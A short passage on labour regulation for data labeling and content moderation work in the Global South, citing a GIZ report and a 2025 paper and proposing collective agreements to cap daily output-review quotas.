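Rules on software that manages workers are still new in the Global South, according to GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026). In *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Du and Okolo (2025) call for laws specifically on data labeling and moderation that would provide mental health support and paid time off and protect collective bargaining. A collective agreement could limit how many outputs a person has to judge in a day, which none of these measures would do on its own.
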